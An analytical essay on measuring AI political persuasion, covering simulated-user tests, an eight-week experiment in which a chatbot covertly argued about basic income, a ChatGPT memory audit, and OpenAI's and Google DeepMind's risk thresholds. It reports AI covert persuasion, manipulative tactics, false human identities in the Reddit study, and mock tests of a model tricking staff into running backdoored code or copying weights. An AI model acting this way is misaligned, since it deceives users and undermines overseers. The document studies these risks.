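Simulated users can distort even measurements of propensity, because what a persuader says depends on how the user responds. Akbulut and colleagues found more than twice as many model replies with manipulative tactics in simulated conversations about public policy as in real ones.

| Instructions to the tested model | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
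|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Goal plus tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The simulation reproduced the comparison between instructions much better than the absolute rates. Asking for manipulative tactics roughly tripled their frequency in both settings, and the most common tactics in both were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and the maligning of out-groups. A simulated test might show that one prompt produces more manipulation than another, but not predict how often users will encounter it. When the model was instructed to help the simulated user reach their own decision, only 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, so the high rates aren't just due to a judge labelling everything as manipulation.

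Akbulut and colleagues think the gap probably comes from differences in how real and simulated participants behave. That seems plausible, since two of the four personas had instructions to resist, and a persuader that keeps meeting objections may try harsher tactics. But if the researchers also gave the persuader the more adversarial prompts that simulated conversations allow, those prompts could explain part of the gap. Using the same prompts with real and simulated participants would settle this.

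### Validating an automated test

A developer can find out what a simulated test is good for by running it alongside a human experiment:

1. Recruit people, record their profiles and first ratings, and randomly assign them to a control group or to generic, tailored or wrongly tailored persuasion. Use several models as persuaders.
2. Create a simulated user from each person's profile and first rating. Put it in the same condition, with the same topic and persuader.
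3. Compare how the two experiments rank the models.
4. Compare the size of the effects, after subtracting any change in each control group.
5. Compare the added effect of tailoring.

The developer should decide beforehand how closely results from simulated users must match those from real users, and ideally have people check how the conversations are labelled. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), for example, used language models both to simulate users and to label users' stances and reactions. If the labelling model misreads real users in the same way that the simulating model misrepresents them, simulated and real users will look more alike than they are.

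Ten models are too few for the ranking unless the agreement is very strong. Different versions and prompts can increase the number of cases, but closely related versions provide less independent evidence.

If the simulation gets the order right but exaggerates the effects, a correction might help. Shanghai AI Lab suggests that simulated voters could be useful once researchers remove such deviations, but its own data show that a simple correction isn't enough. On average, the models' success rate with people was about 0.67 times their rate with the simulated voter. Multiplying each simulated score by 0.67 gives 60% for GPT-4o, which persuaded 43.5% of people, and 37% for o4-mini, which persuaded 54.3%. Any correction a developer chooses should work on models that weren't used to calculate it.

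The added effect of tailoring takes the most participants to validate, because detecting one as small as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found requires about 19,000 people per group. A modest experiment could show that a simulation exaggerates the effect by several points, but not confirm that it gets a small effect right. The wrongly tailored group provides another check, because if simulated users respond much better to the right profile than to the wrong one, and real people respond only slightly better, the simulation is probably relying on stereotypes.

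A good simulation of the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues should reproduce the small effect they found, so reusing their data to test simulations would save a lot of money. But the result may be in the training data of any model trained after they published, so a simulation using such a model would also need to pass a test on unpublished data.

The permitted uses should depend on which comparisons the test passes.

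| What matches the human results | What the developer can use the test for |
|---|---|
| None of the comparisons | Finding faults in the set-up and collecting examples of tactics |
| Ranking of models | Choosing which models and prompts to test on people first |
| Ranking and size of effects | Estimating the total effect for similar models and topics |
| Added effect of tailoring as well | Comparing ways of tailoring on similar people and topics |

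For belief change, the published evidence doesn't yet justify going beyond the first row, though it seems close to justifying the second. Even then, a low simulated score shouldn't be a reason to skip testing a model on people. A developer that ran human tests only on the five models that scored highest with Shanghai AI Lab's simulated voter would have skipped o4-mini, which persuaded more people than six of the other nine models did.

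## Checking whether laboratory effects hold in ordinary use

In nearly all the human experiments so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to read or discuss it. Outside an experiment, a voter can ignore a campaign's message, stop replying, change the subject, or hear the other side from a friend.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance and more or less guarantee receipt. Across everyone a campaign tries to reach, the result is roughly

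average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those people

If a conversation moves people by 8 points but only 2% of the voters a campaign contacts have one, the average effect across all those contacted is 0.16 points. Even that figure assumes the 2% respond like survey participants. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than most, and may have firmer views.

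Researchers can test how much each of these favourable conditions matters by removing it.

| What a survey experiment supplies | How to test persuasion without it |
|---|---|
| Attention | Send messages through an ordinary channel to a random half of a list, then survey the whole list |
| Willingness to talk | Invite a random half of a group to chat, without payment, then survey the whole group |
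| One topic | Give people a general chatbot for weeks and let them choose what to discuss |
| No opposing voice | Let a random half of the participants hear the other side afterwards |

Surveying the whole list keeps the comparison random, since people who answer political messages differ from people who don't.

There is already some evidence on how opposing arguments affect AI persuasion. Costello and colleagues found that a correction could reverse the belief in conspiracy theories that their models had created, though a correction from researchers probably carries more authority than a reply from a rival campaign. People can also argue back themselves, but they seem to do so less with a chatbot. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to a language model, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back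 less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may well argue back more about politics. But most chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, so the AI's persuasive advantage could carry over to ordinary use.

Another difference is whether people know what the chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. A company that wanted to influence its users would therefore have a reason to hide its aim, but it would then have to wait for a suitable moment to bring up the subject.

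### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this kind of hidden influence. They built a general chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to get used to it, and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

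| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |
| Stealth | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue about basic income | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Arguments against the person's view of basic income |

The subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers expected views on it to be fairly easy to change, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs or money. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to argue against the person's existing view in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted in. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

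The chatbot could know quite a lot about its users, because the researchers asked people who already used another AI to bring a "handoff document", in which that AI passed on their preferences, instructions and past conversations. Each person's earlier survey answers also determined which side the chatbot took. But all three groups could bring a handoff document, so the experiment can't show whether the information in it made the chatbot more persuasive.

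The table shows how far each treatment moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Views on basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share taking the promoted side on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

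Velez and colleagues describe the stealth effect as small but statistically significant. Its significance depends on a one-sided test (P = 0.025), which tests only for movement in the intended direction. They had planned this test in advance, but the more common two-sided test would put the result at the 5% threshold. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect. The true effect could be close to zero, and even the top of the interval is about a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

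Part of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. Five weeks in, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then gave everyone an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. People whose chatbot argued for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot argued against it. The average participant had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, and more than half had none.

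These exposure figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on people who did receive an argument. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received at least one by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on those who did is

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

So rarity explains about a factor of two, but an overt conversation was still around five times as effective as the stealth arguments a person received. One likely reason is length, since the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. Having more persuasive conversations didn't obviously help. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 1.87 on average, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

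Timing probably explains some of the gap too. The survey measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, while a stealth argument might have been weeks old. The stealth effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one within seven days. These groups weren't random, so this is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 overt effect would have lasted. In the UK experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's effect faded by about 85% over five to ten months. If the overt effect faded as much, 0.05 standard deviations would remain, close to the stealth effect. A company could also keep its hidden instruction running indefinitely.

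An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that hidden persuasion works better when the subject is sure to come up. For nine days, researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.

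In the main experiment, users in the stealth group agreed more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11). But they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so it isn't clear that a company would lose customers over this.

The voter who worries about her rent would rarely bring up immigration with a chatbot herself. Only 0.3% of conversations on the platform were about immigration, so someone with ten conversations a week would raise it about once every 33 weeks. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%, or roughly one every two weeks. A chatbot with a hidden aim could bring up immigration when she asks about her rent, but she would probably notice if it did so every time.

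A more determined company might shift views more than this experiment did. It could train the model to be persuasive rather than just instructing it to be, make its arguments longer, or feed it biased sources. Its users would also have relied on the same assistant for years, and wouldn't have signed a consent form warning them about persuasive information. But the researchers chose an issue on which views were easier to shift, paid people to keep chatting and steered them towards economics. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. The experiment is good evidence that occasional remarks in a chatbot's answers don't shift views much, but much weaker evidence about what a more aggressive company could do.

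### Whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user

The researchers gave the chatbot in that experiment a hidden aim. A commercial chatbot might also slant its answers without anyone intending it, by adapting to what it remembers about a user. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this just before the 2026 midterm elections. The center's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

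Participants described their politics in a survey that the researchers didn't share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Some questions were about candidates' positions or the government's record, and others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory was on.

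The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose two answers without memory differ in slant by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 points could come from memory. The actual extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale.

CITP also found that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (P < 0.05), a consistent slant that wouldn't appear if memory only made answers more erratic. The slant was subtle and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the results, in which answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government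 websites slightly less often.

For the audit, researchers rated ChatGPT's answers to see whether they varied by user, but didn't test whether reading them changed people's opinions. The direction of the slant also differs from most persuasion experiments, in which the model argues against the person's view. An answer that leans towards a voter's own party might strengthen her opinion, or she might learn nothing new from it. The variation also isn't necessarily all bad. If ChatGPT remembers that the voter is struggling with her rent, it could reasonably say more about the candidates' housing policies.

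A researcher could measure persuasion by randomly assigning users to have memory on or off for several months and then comparing the two groups' views. The experiment would need about 4,900 people per group to detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, as in the stealth experiment, even if the researcher adjusted for prior attitudes that correlated at 0.8 with the final ones.

Using real accounts is a clear strength of the Princeton design. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which language models posed as users with various political views. Simulating users costs less than using real accounts and lets researchers control exactly what the chatbot learns about the user. But a model playing a conservative may reveal its politics much more plainly than a real conservative who mostly asks about recipes and spreadsheets, so the audit could exaggerate how much answers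 differ in practice.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied persuasion in a real setting by posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, the forum on which OpenAI had based its test. Their 2025 summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, calls the work a "Large-Scale Online Field Experiment". For some comments, a language model first inferred the poster's age, gender, political orientation and other personal traits from their earlier posts. The researchers did not tell users about the experiment, and nobody had consented to taking part or to having their traits inferred.

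*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing people's minds. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

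The lack of consent and the lies also weaken the study as evidence. A comment from a supposed trauma counsellor may persuade people because they trust a counsellor's experience, and honest human users couldn't match that unless they had such experience. The 98th percentile ranking therefore reflects invented identities as well as the quality of the arguments. That ranking also compares the AI with human users, not tailored comments with generic ones, so it is no evidence that the inferred traits helped. Because people didn't know they were in an experiment, the researchers couldn't ask them to rate their views before and after, or check months later whether they still held the new view. Other researchers can't ethically repeat the experiment to settle these questions.

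Linch argues that the unfairness makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to cause serious harm will also lie. That's reasonable as a point about the total effect a dishonest user could achieve. But r/ChangeMyView is an unusually favourable place to attempt persuasion, because its posters ask to be argued with. The AI started with a topic and with people who were already paying attention and willing to talk. The forum did at least allow opposing arguments, since anyone could reply.

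### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, we should see signs of it by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Tadepalli would have expected the Republicans to beat their polls.

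This is rather weak evidence about tailored persuasion. An AI-generated video that millions of people see is closer to an ordinary ad than to a conversation. And no one knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. If the ads gained them one point, a polling error of four points in the other direction would hide that gain.

AI text messages match the experiments more closely. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day with voters, record what voters care about, and sometimes try to change their minds. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

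That makes 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters on the campaign's list. If everyone who replied were as easy to persuade as the people in the overt conversation about basic income, where support moved by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters, or 0.36% of its list. A few hundred votes can decide a local race, but the true figure is probably much lower, because views on a candidate are harder to change and many of those who reply may already agree.

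The reply rate measures reach but can't show whether the texts persuaded anyone. To find out, the campaign could have randomly left some voters off the list and surveyed everyone afterwards. Testing the effect on turnout would have been even simpler, since US states record who voted, though not for whom.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly accepts that models are persuasive but argues that getting someone's attention is the hard part, and that this will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. Yet the estimate Simon cites from Chen and colleagues already includes the cost of reaching people, and it puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those rates, $1 million would persuade 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. If the estimate is right, limited attention makes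 AI much less powerful than the experiments suggest, but campaigns would still have a good reason to use it.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is decent evidence that a good model doesn't guarantee an audience. But OpenAI could only report the operations it had found, and the most skilful ones may be the hardest to find.

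The main reply to these arguments is that AI may not need to compete for attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that might be impossible to avoid because it influences a decision-maker, their allies, their constituents and almost all the information they see. A politician who relies on one assistant for daily briefings gives it her attention and chooses the topics herself. Ordinary voters already do this to some extent. CITP cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults, depending on the question, had used AI for election information. The 1.7% reply rate to a campaign text is a poor guide to how these people would respond to a slanted answer from an AI they had consulted.

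The eight-week experiment is the best evidence on regular users so far, and it is somewhat reassuring. But its participants mostly received brief remarks on a subject they hadn't asked about. Neither the experiment nor the election results test the very different case of someone asking a trusted assistant whom to vote for or whether to approve a policy. Such requests seem rare among the general public. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But if the danger lies mainly with a few powerful people, an average over all users won't reveal it.

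People who take the risk seriously don't necessarily think today's models are having large effects. Linch's best guess, based more on real-world evidence than on experiments, is that AI is currently somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), he argues that AI could soon become considerably more persuasive than any human, and that this could help it take control from people. The lack of visible effects in 2026 is evidence against large effects from current campaigns, but only weak evidence about a much more capable model that people consult all day.

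It also matters whether anyone would notice if the effects grew. Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, where independent auditors can look for it. The Princeton results suggest that finding it will be harder than it sounds. Many auditors send questions directly to the underlying model, without any user's memory, so they would miss a slant that appears only for certain people. Using real accounts solves that problem, but 160 volunteers are unlikely to include the few officials whom an attacker would most want to influence.

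## Writing persuasion into risk thresholds

A persuasion test can hold up a release only if the developer has decided beforehand which result would be bad enough. For biological weapons, developers can describe such a result fairly concretely, such as a model enabling someone with basic training to create a known threat. Nobody has an equally concrete description for persuasion. OpenAI wrote a persuasion scale in December 2023 and dropped it 16 months later. Google DeepMind added a threshold in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory.

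### OpenAI's scale of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of persuasion risk, which apply to fixed texts and to conversations.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Much the same as hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams |
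| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A superhuman threat to states and democracy |

None of the levels mentions tailoring, although OpenAI's announcement two months earlier had put "individualized persuasion" at the top of its list. The scale measures the total effect of the model's output, so a model could reach any level with generic arguments. That seems right for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because a campaign can win voters over without tailoring its messages. Tailoring then matters mainly as one technique testers should try when they look for the limit of a model's persuasiveness.

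An evaluator could test for the medium level by using randomly chosen people as the human baseline. The high level is much harder to test, because OpenAI didn't explain who counts as a country-wide change agent. If it meant someone like the leader of a mass movement, much of that person's influence comes from fame, trust and an organisation, which a text chat can't reproduce. In the UK experiments with expert persuaders, AI models had about 1.6 times the effect of elite debaters. That is clearly beyond medium, but it may not be high, since nobody knows how much a famous leader would change a stranger's mind in a 14-minute text chat. The scale has no level for a model that is more persuasive than professionals but couldn't start a mass movement.

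The critical level requires the model to convince almost anyone. A model that could get one official in ten to hand over classified files would fall far short of that level, but a foreign government could do enormous damage with it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleased that the framework existed but thought its critical thresholds in general were too high, given how much could be lost if OpenAI got them wrong. OpenAI called the levels speculative and expected to refine them.

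### The digital "friend" and other proposed tests

To show how it might justify a rating, OpenAI filled in a mock scorecard for an imaginary model that was at medium risk before safeguards and low risk after them. The results were placeholders such as "X%". One test was a long-term, one-to-one conversation between a person and a digital "friend", either a model or a human. OpenAI would compare how much each kind of friend changed the person's belief about a political issue.

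This is probably the closest anyone has come to specifying a test of the kind of tailoring people fear. A friend who has chatted with the voter for months would know that her rent went up when an investment fund bought her building, and could wait for a bad week to bring up immigration. The test wouldn't isolate the effect of tailoring, though, because the human friend would get to know her too. To isolate it, OpenAI would need another model friend with no memory of earlier conversations.

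The test would also be expensive and hard to justify. It would require paying people to act as friends for months, and participants might become attached to a companion with a hidden political aim. OpenAI's published persuasion tests instead used short texts, single conversations and games between models. The eight-week experiment with a hidden instruction about basic income is a little closer to the proposed test, but its chatbot was a general assistant and was not compared with a human.

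Several other tests on the mock scorecard measured actions instead of opinions. One would check whether employees entered their login details on a fake site after receiving phishing emails written by a model. In others, a model would try to get OpenAI staff to run code with a hidden backdoor or to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new location. Another would check whether a biology laboratory approved subtly dangerous research proposals. These tests are much closer to severe harm than a survey about immigration, because someone who could do the same things outside a test could steal a model or start a dangerous experiment. They also suit threats that need only a few successes. A model that fools 2% of employees at a company of 3,000 has fooled 60 people, but an effect on 2% of participants would hardly change the average in a survey experiment.

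### What "high" and "critical" would have stopped

OpenAI planned to rate each model before and after safeguards. For the rating before safeguards, testers would use the most effective prompts they knew and fine-tune the model for misuse. They would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power used in training more than doubled, or after a major advance in algorithms.

If a model had been rated high for persuasion before safeguards, OpenAI would have had to strengthen its security against theft of the model, and could have released the model only once safeguards had lowered the rating to medium. A critical rating would also have stopped all further development except safety work until safeguards had lowered the rating to high. In that case, OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

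OpenAI used persuasion as its worked example of a high rating. In the example, the Preparedness team raises a newly trained model's rating to high in its monthly report, and the chair of an internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. The company then prepares defences against those likely to steal the model, including foreign disinformation groups. Its leadership approves the plan, though the board can overrule that decision. OpenAI releases the model after more tests and an outside audit confirm that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium. A high rating would therefore delay a release but not necessarily cancel it.

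OpenAI didn't specify which safeguards would reduce a model's persuasiveness from that of a national leader to that of an op-ed. Its general list included refusing certain requests and restricting release to trusted users. Refusals are hard to apply to persuasion because many harmless requests look the same as harmful ones. A student arguing for tighter immigration limits in a class debate needs much the same text as a campaign does. Restricting access would work better, but it would keep a generally useful model from most customers because of its persuasive ability.

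### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the earlier version. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI now tracks a capability in this way only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
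- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they fail. Severity was probably the main reason, because the same sentence mentions OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That definition had barely changed since 2023, when a catastrophic risk already meant hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. OpenAI still included persuasion that year and justified the high level by persuasion's effect on elections, without explaining how a stolen election would lead to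 deaths or losses on that scale.

Whether persuasion meets a severity threshold depends partly on what counts as harm. Shevlane and colleagues counted a comparable disruption of the social and political order as extreme, so a manipulated election could qualify. Under OpenAI's definition, it would qualify only through its consequences, such as a war. Fraud could in principle reach the financial threshold directly, but if the average victim lost $2,000, a scam would need 100 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses.

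Persuasion could reasonably count as net new. In 2023, OpenAI worried largely about how cheap persuasion would become, and the criterion explicitly allows for changes in cost. But the saving so far seems modest, as Chen and colleagues estimate the cost per persuaded voter at roughly half to three-quarters of the usual figure.

Mass persuasion is less likely to meet the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable than persuasion aimed at a few people is. Changes in opinion often fade within months, and a correction can reverse some of them. But a change of mind doesn't undo what people have already done, such as voters electing a candidate or an official revealing a password.

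Persuasion seems to do worst on measurability. A test would have to track the potential for severe harm, but most existing tests measure survey answers, small donations or petition signatures. Effects on attitudes may not predict effects on behaviour, let alone severe harm. Even a perfect estimate of how persuasive a conversation is would leave out how many people the persuader could reach.

This would be a good reason to do more research before setting a threshold, and OpenAI created a list for that purpose, called "Research Categories", which covers capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to work out how those harms could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to this list, even though it can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It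 left persuasion off the list, which is perhaps the hardest choice in the update to defend.

Parts of the old category survived under other names. In 2023, OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering as part of persuasion. The new research list includes "Long-range Autonomy", which covers successful social engineering by an AI when an attack requires it, and "Undermining Safeguards", which covers deception of the people or systems overseeing a model. So OpenAI still considers cases in which a model tricks someone during a cyberattack, but it no longer has a category for a model that changes the political beliefs of millions of people.

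In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, The Decoder reported. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI removed persuasion because it thought the capability was far off.

### The substitutes and their critics

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three things that would replace the tests: the Model Spec, a document about how OpenAI's models should behave; a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI also mentions continuing research on persuasive and emotional effects, and support for technical standards and laws that help people trace where AI-generated content came from.

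Tracing content helps with a fake photograph of a politician but does very little for a voter who chats with a persuasive model, since she may already know she is talking to an AI. Usage rules can deter a law-abiding campaign, but not a foreign intelligence service. Against such users, OpenAI relies mainly on finding and banning accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. The operators had built a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases, one Russian and one Iranian, involving false-front journalists and a think tank.

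These investigations are useful, but they look for covert influence operations, which OpenAI defines as deceptive because the people behind them hide their identity or intentions. The 2023 tests would have measured how much a model could change someone's mind, whoever used it. OpenAI also sees only activity on its own services. An operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers has no account to ban, and even a small model of this kind can be quite persuasive.

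Fortune (2025) covered criticism of the new framework, including of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's conditions for using the clause, it would have to publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause doesn't affect persuasion, because the framework no longer has requirements for it.

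Fortune also observed, correctly, that persuasiveness isn't necessarily dangerous, and gave the example of dialogues that led people to question conspiracy theories. But this is a weak argument for leaving persuasion out of the framework, because OpenAI expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the capabilities it tracks. Knowledge of biology, for example, can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

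OpenAI's 2026 publications give little sign that persuasion is returning to the framework. When concerns about cybersecurity led the company to slow training in August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework, but the changes it described concern security, monitoring and alignment. In September, *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 announcement when citing the framework under which OpenAI had rated its new model critical for cybersecurity. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has sections on containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and preventing misuse after release, but none of its headings mentions persuasion or manipulation.

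### Manipulation in a framework written for regulators

Persuasion returned in another OpenAI document under the name "harmful manipulation." The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. OpenAI presumably included it because of these legal requirements, since the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks and still excludes persuasion.

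This changes the direction European policy was taking a year earlier. When OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, Fortune reported that the EU was making it voluntary rather than mandatory to test models for their potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns that manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The description doesn't mention tailoring. It would cover a campaign that sent everyone the same false message, but it's less clear whether it would cover one that openly sent each voter honest arguments chosen for that voter.

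The document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. Its definition of systemic risk includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. At $2,000 per victim, a scam would reach $1 billion with 500,000 victims instead of 100 million. But "single incident" is hard to apply to persuasion. If criminals defraud half a million people in separate conversations over a year, a regulator could treat that as one incident or as 500,000. Gradual damage to public debate is even harder to count this way, although the definition isn't limited to deaths and financial losses.

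Including manipulation has had few practical consequences so far. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, and estimates how likely and how severe those harms are. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing beforehand. OpenAI's general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but without a tier for manipulation, it's hard to see what result would make the risk unacceptable.

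### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold has several conditions, and a model must meet all of them to reach it.

- It must have "manipulative capabilities". Skill at honest argument presumably isn't enough.
- It must be able to change people "systematically and substantially". A few striking successes wouldn't count, but the sentence gives no minimum effect.
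- It must change both beliefs and behaviour. Google DeepMind's own study found clearer effects on beliefs than on behaviour.
- The change must happen in "identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind's published tests have used public policy, investing and health.
- It must happen "over the course of interactions with the model". This fits a chatbot better than an AI-written article that millions of people read without ever talking to the model.
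- The result must reasonably be "additional expected harm at severe scale".

The threshold emphasizes interactions, which give a model time to learn about the person and can allow it to tailor its approach. Tailoring is not required, however, so a model that manipulated everyone with the same script could also meet the threshold.

The condition about harm is the hardest to test. Google measures "additional" harm against a world without generative AI, so a model should be compared with what human manipulators could already do, not with last year's model. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose the yearly chance that a manipulation campaign causes a crisis costing $500 billion is 1% without generative AI and 2% with the model. The additional expected harm is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year. Nobody can estimate either probability with much confidence,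 and knowing how much better a model does than a set of flip cards barely helps.

A threshold can instead be a definite number, such as the 60% success rate that Shanghai AI Lab uses as an early warning. A number is easier to check and harder for a company to explain away. But far more models exceeded 60% with a simulated voter than with people, so the usefulness of a precise number depends on the quality of the test. Google's threshold is based on a better question, but one that is much harder to answer.

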